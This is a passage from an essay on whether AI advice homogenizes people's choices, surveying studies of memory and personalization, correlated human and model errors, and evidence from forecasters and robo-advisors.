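Tan, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *MemBubble*, took preferences from 1,000 real conversations and asked models related questions that didn't require those preferences. For example, someone might have wanted Python for one programming task and now need a language for a different one. Each model answered every question ten times. All ten answers were essentially the same in about 6 percent of cases without memory, and in about 34 percent with systems that store and retrieve facts about the user. Giving the models the full text of earlier conversations had little effect on average, so the loss of variety came mostly from how these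 systems select and present what they remember. Instructing the models to give diverse answers didn't help much.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, found a similar effect on advice. They paired 100 requests for advice with 50 invented people and recorded which useful options each of 13 models left out. Giving the models user profiles and memories made their results on this test about 42 percent worse on average.

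Neither study measured whether different users received different advice. If Ann's assistant always suggests cautious options and Bill's always suggests bold ones, each sees little variety, but together they try a wide range. Matz, Klugescheid and colleagues (2025), in *The Basic B\*\*\*\* Effect*, measured variety both within each user's choices and between users. They had GPT‑4o choose between pages that 1,000 Facebook users already followed. An AI with no personal information favoured popular pages, which made users' choices more alike. Adding personal information cut that effect by more than half, but the personalised AI reduced the range of topics within each user's choices more than the generic AI did.

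A second experiment gave 348 people a catalogue of 150 films, books or podcasts and asked them to pick 10 to 15. AI agents then chose for the same people. Compared with people's own choices, the generic agent's were far more popular, while the personalized agent's were less popular but covered a narrower range.

Personalization can therefore lower ρ across society, but it may also remove some of the accidents by which people discover new tastes. A law graduate whose assistant remembers two years of conversations about legal work may never see teaching among its suggestions.

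The same experiment also tested a milder form of steering, the order of the catalogue. Some people saw it in random order, while others saw it sorted by ChatGPT, with or without personal information. The order made almost no difference to how unusual or varied people's own choices were. Variety fell when the AI chose for people, which suggests that acting without asking does more to make people alike than reordering a list. But participants could browse all 150 items, and an assistant that mentioned only three would probably have more influence.

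### The case for worrying less

Human advice follows fashions and rules of thumb too. Parents push their children towards the same few professions, and doctors trained in the same decade often share habits. The comparison with people choosing alone assumed that their errors correlate at 0.1. At 0.3, the top of the range that Spiro cites, the variance of their average error would be 18, the same as with the AI. The AI would then give each person better advice without adding shared error.

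Uniform advice is also desirable when one answer is right for nearly everyone. Nobody benefits from conflicting advice about whether to drink antifreeze or pay extra for an identical fund. Good models agree partly because they have all learned the right answer.

Users ask different questions and describe themselves differently, so even a single model has reason to vary its advice. In the simulations of GPT‑5.2's lifetime financial advice, different people's prompts led to different amounts of wealth at 60. But this variation protects people only if the model responds to the differences that matter. If a client's stated risk tolerance determines almost all of the advice, she gains little from describing the rest of her life.

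Shared errors can also be easier to correct. A company can fix a mistake for all its users with one update, whereas thousands of advisers who believe in expensive funds would each have to change their minds.

Finally, people who treat an AI's answer as advice combine it with their own judgment, so its errors affect them less. In the savings model, suppose everyone moves five eighths of the way from their own figure to the AI's, and people's errors are independent of the AI's.

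| How people decide | Average loss per person | Variance of the group's average error |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 60 | 6 |
| By following the AI exactly | 36 | 18 |
| By combining the AI's figure with their own | 22.5 | 8 |

Combining the two is best for each person and removes more than half of the shared error that following the AI exactly would produce. This is another reason for welfarists to prefer advice to override. But the assumption that people's errors are independent of the AI's may be too generous. Spiro compared five subject areas and found that human forecasters, before ChatGPT existed, tended to overestimate in the same areas where the models later did. With so few areas, the pattern could be due to chance, but models might well learn people's mistakes from what people write.

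### What happens when people act on the advice

Most of this evidence concerns what models write. Spiro instead looked for the models' influence on forecasters at the site Metaculus. He examined 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's release and detected no shift towards the models' forecasts beyond the movement towards the right answer. The study had only about a 23 percent chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it estimated. Metaculus forecasters were also more accurate than the models, so they had little reason to copy them.

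Other studies have found that people's choices became more alike. Vanguard's clients held a narrower range of portfolios after joining its robo-advisor, and Conlon and Schwardmann's chatbot brought people with opposing leanings closer together. But the chatbot also made people more accurate when there was a correct answer, so convergence alone is not evidence of harm.

Researchers have not yet shown whether people who use the same assistant end up in the same careers, funds or treatments more often than they otherwise would, or whether those shared choices turn out badly. An AI company could find out by giving randomly chosen groups of users different versions of its model and following them for several years. For careers, it would have to randomize whole towns instead of individuals, because advice that leads many users into accounting can also make accounting jobs harder to get for graduates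 who have never used an assistant.
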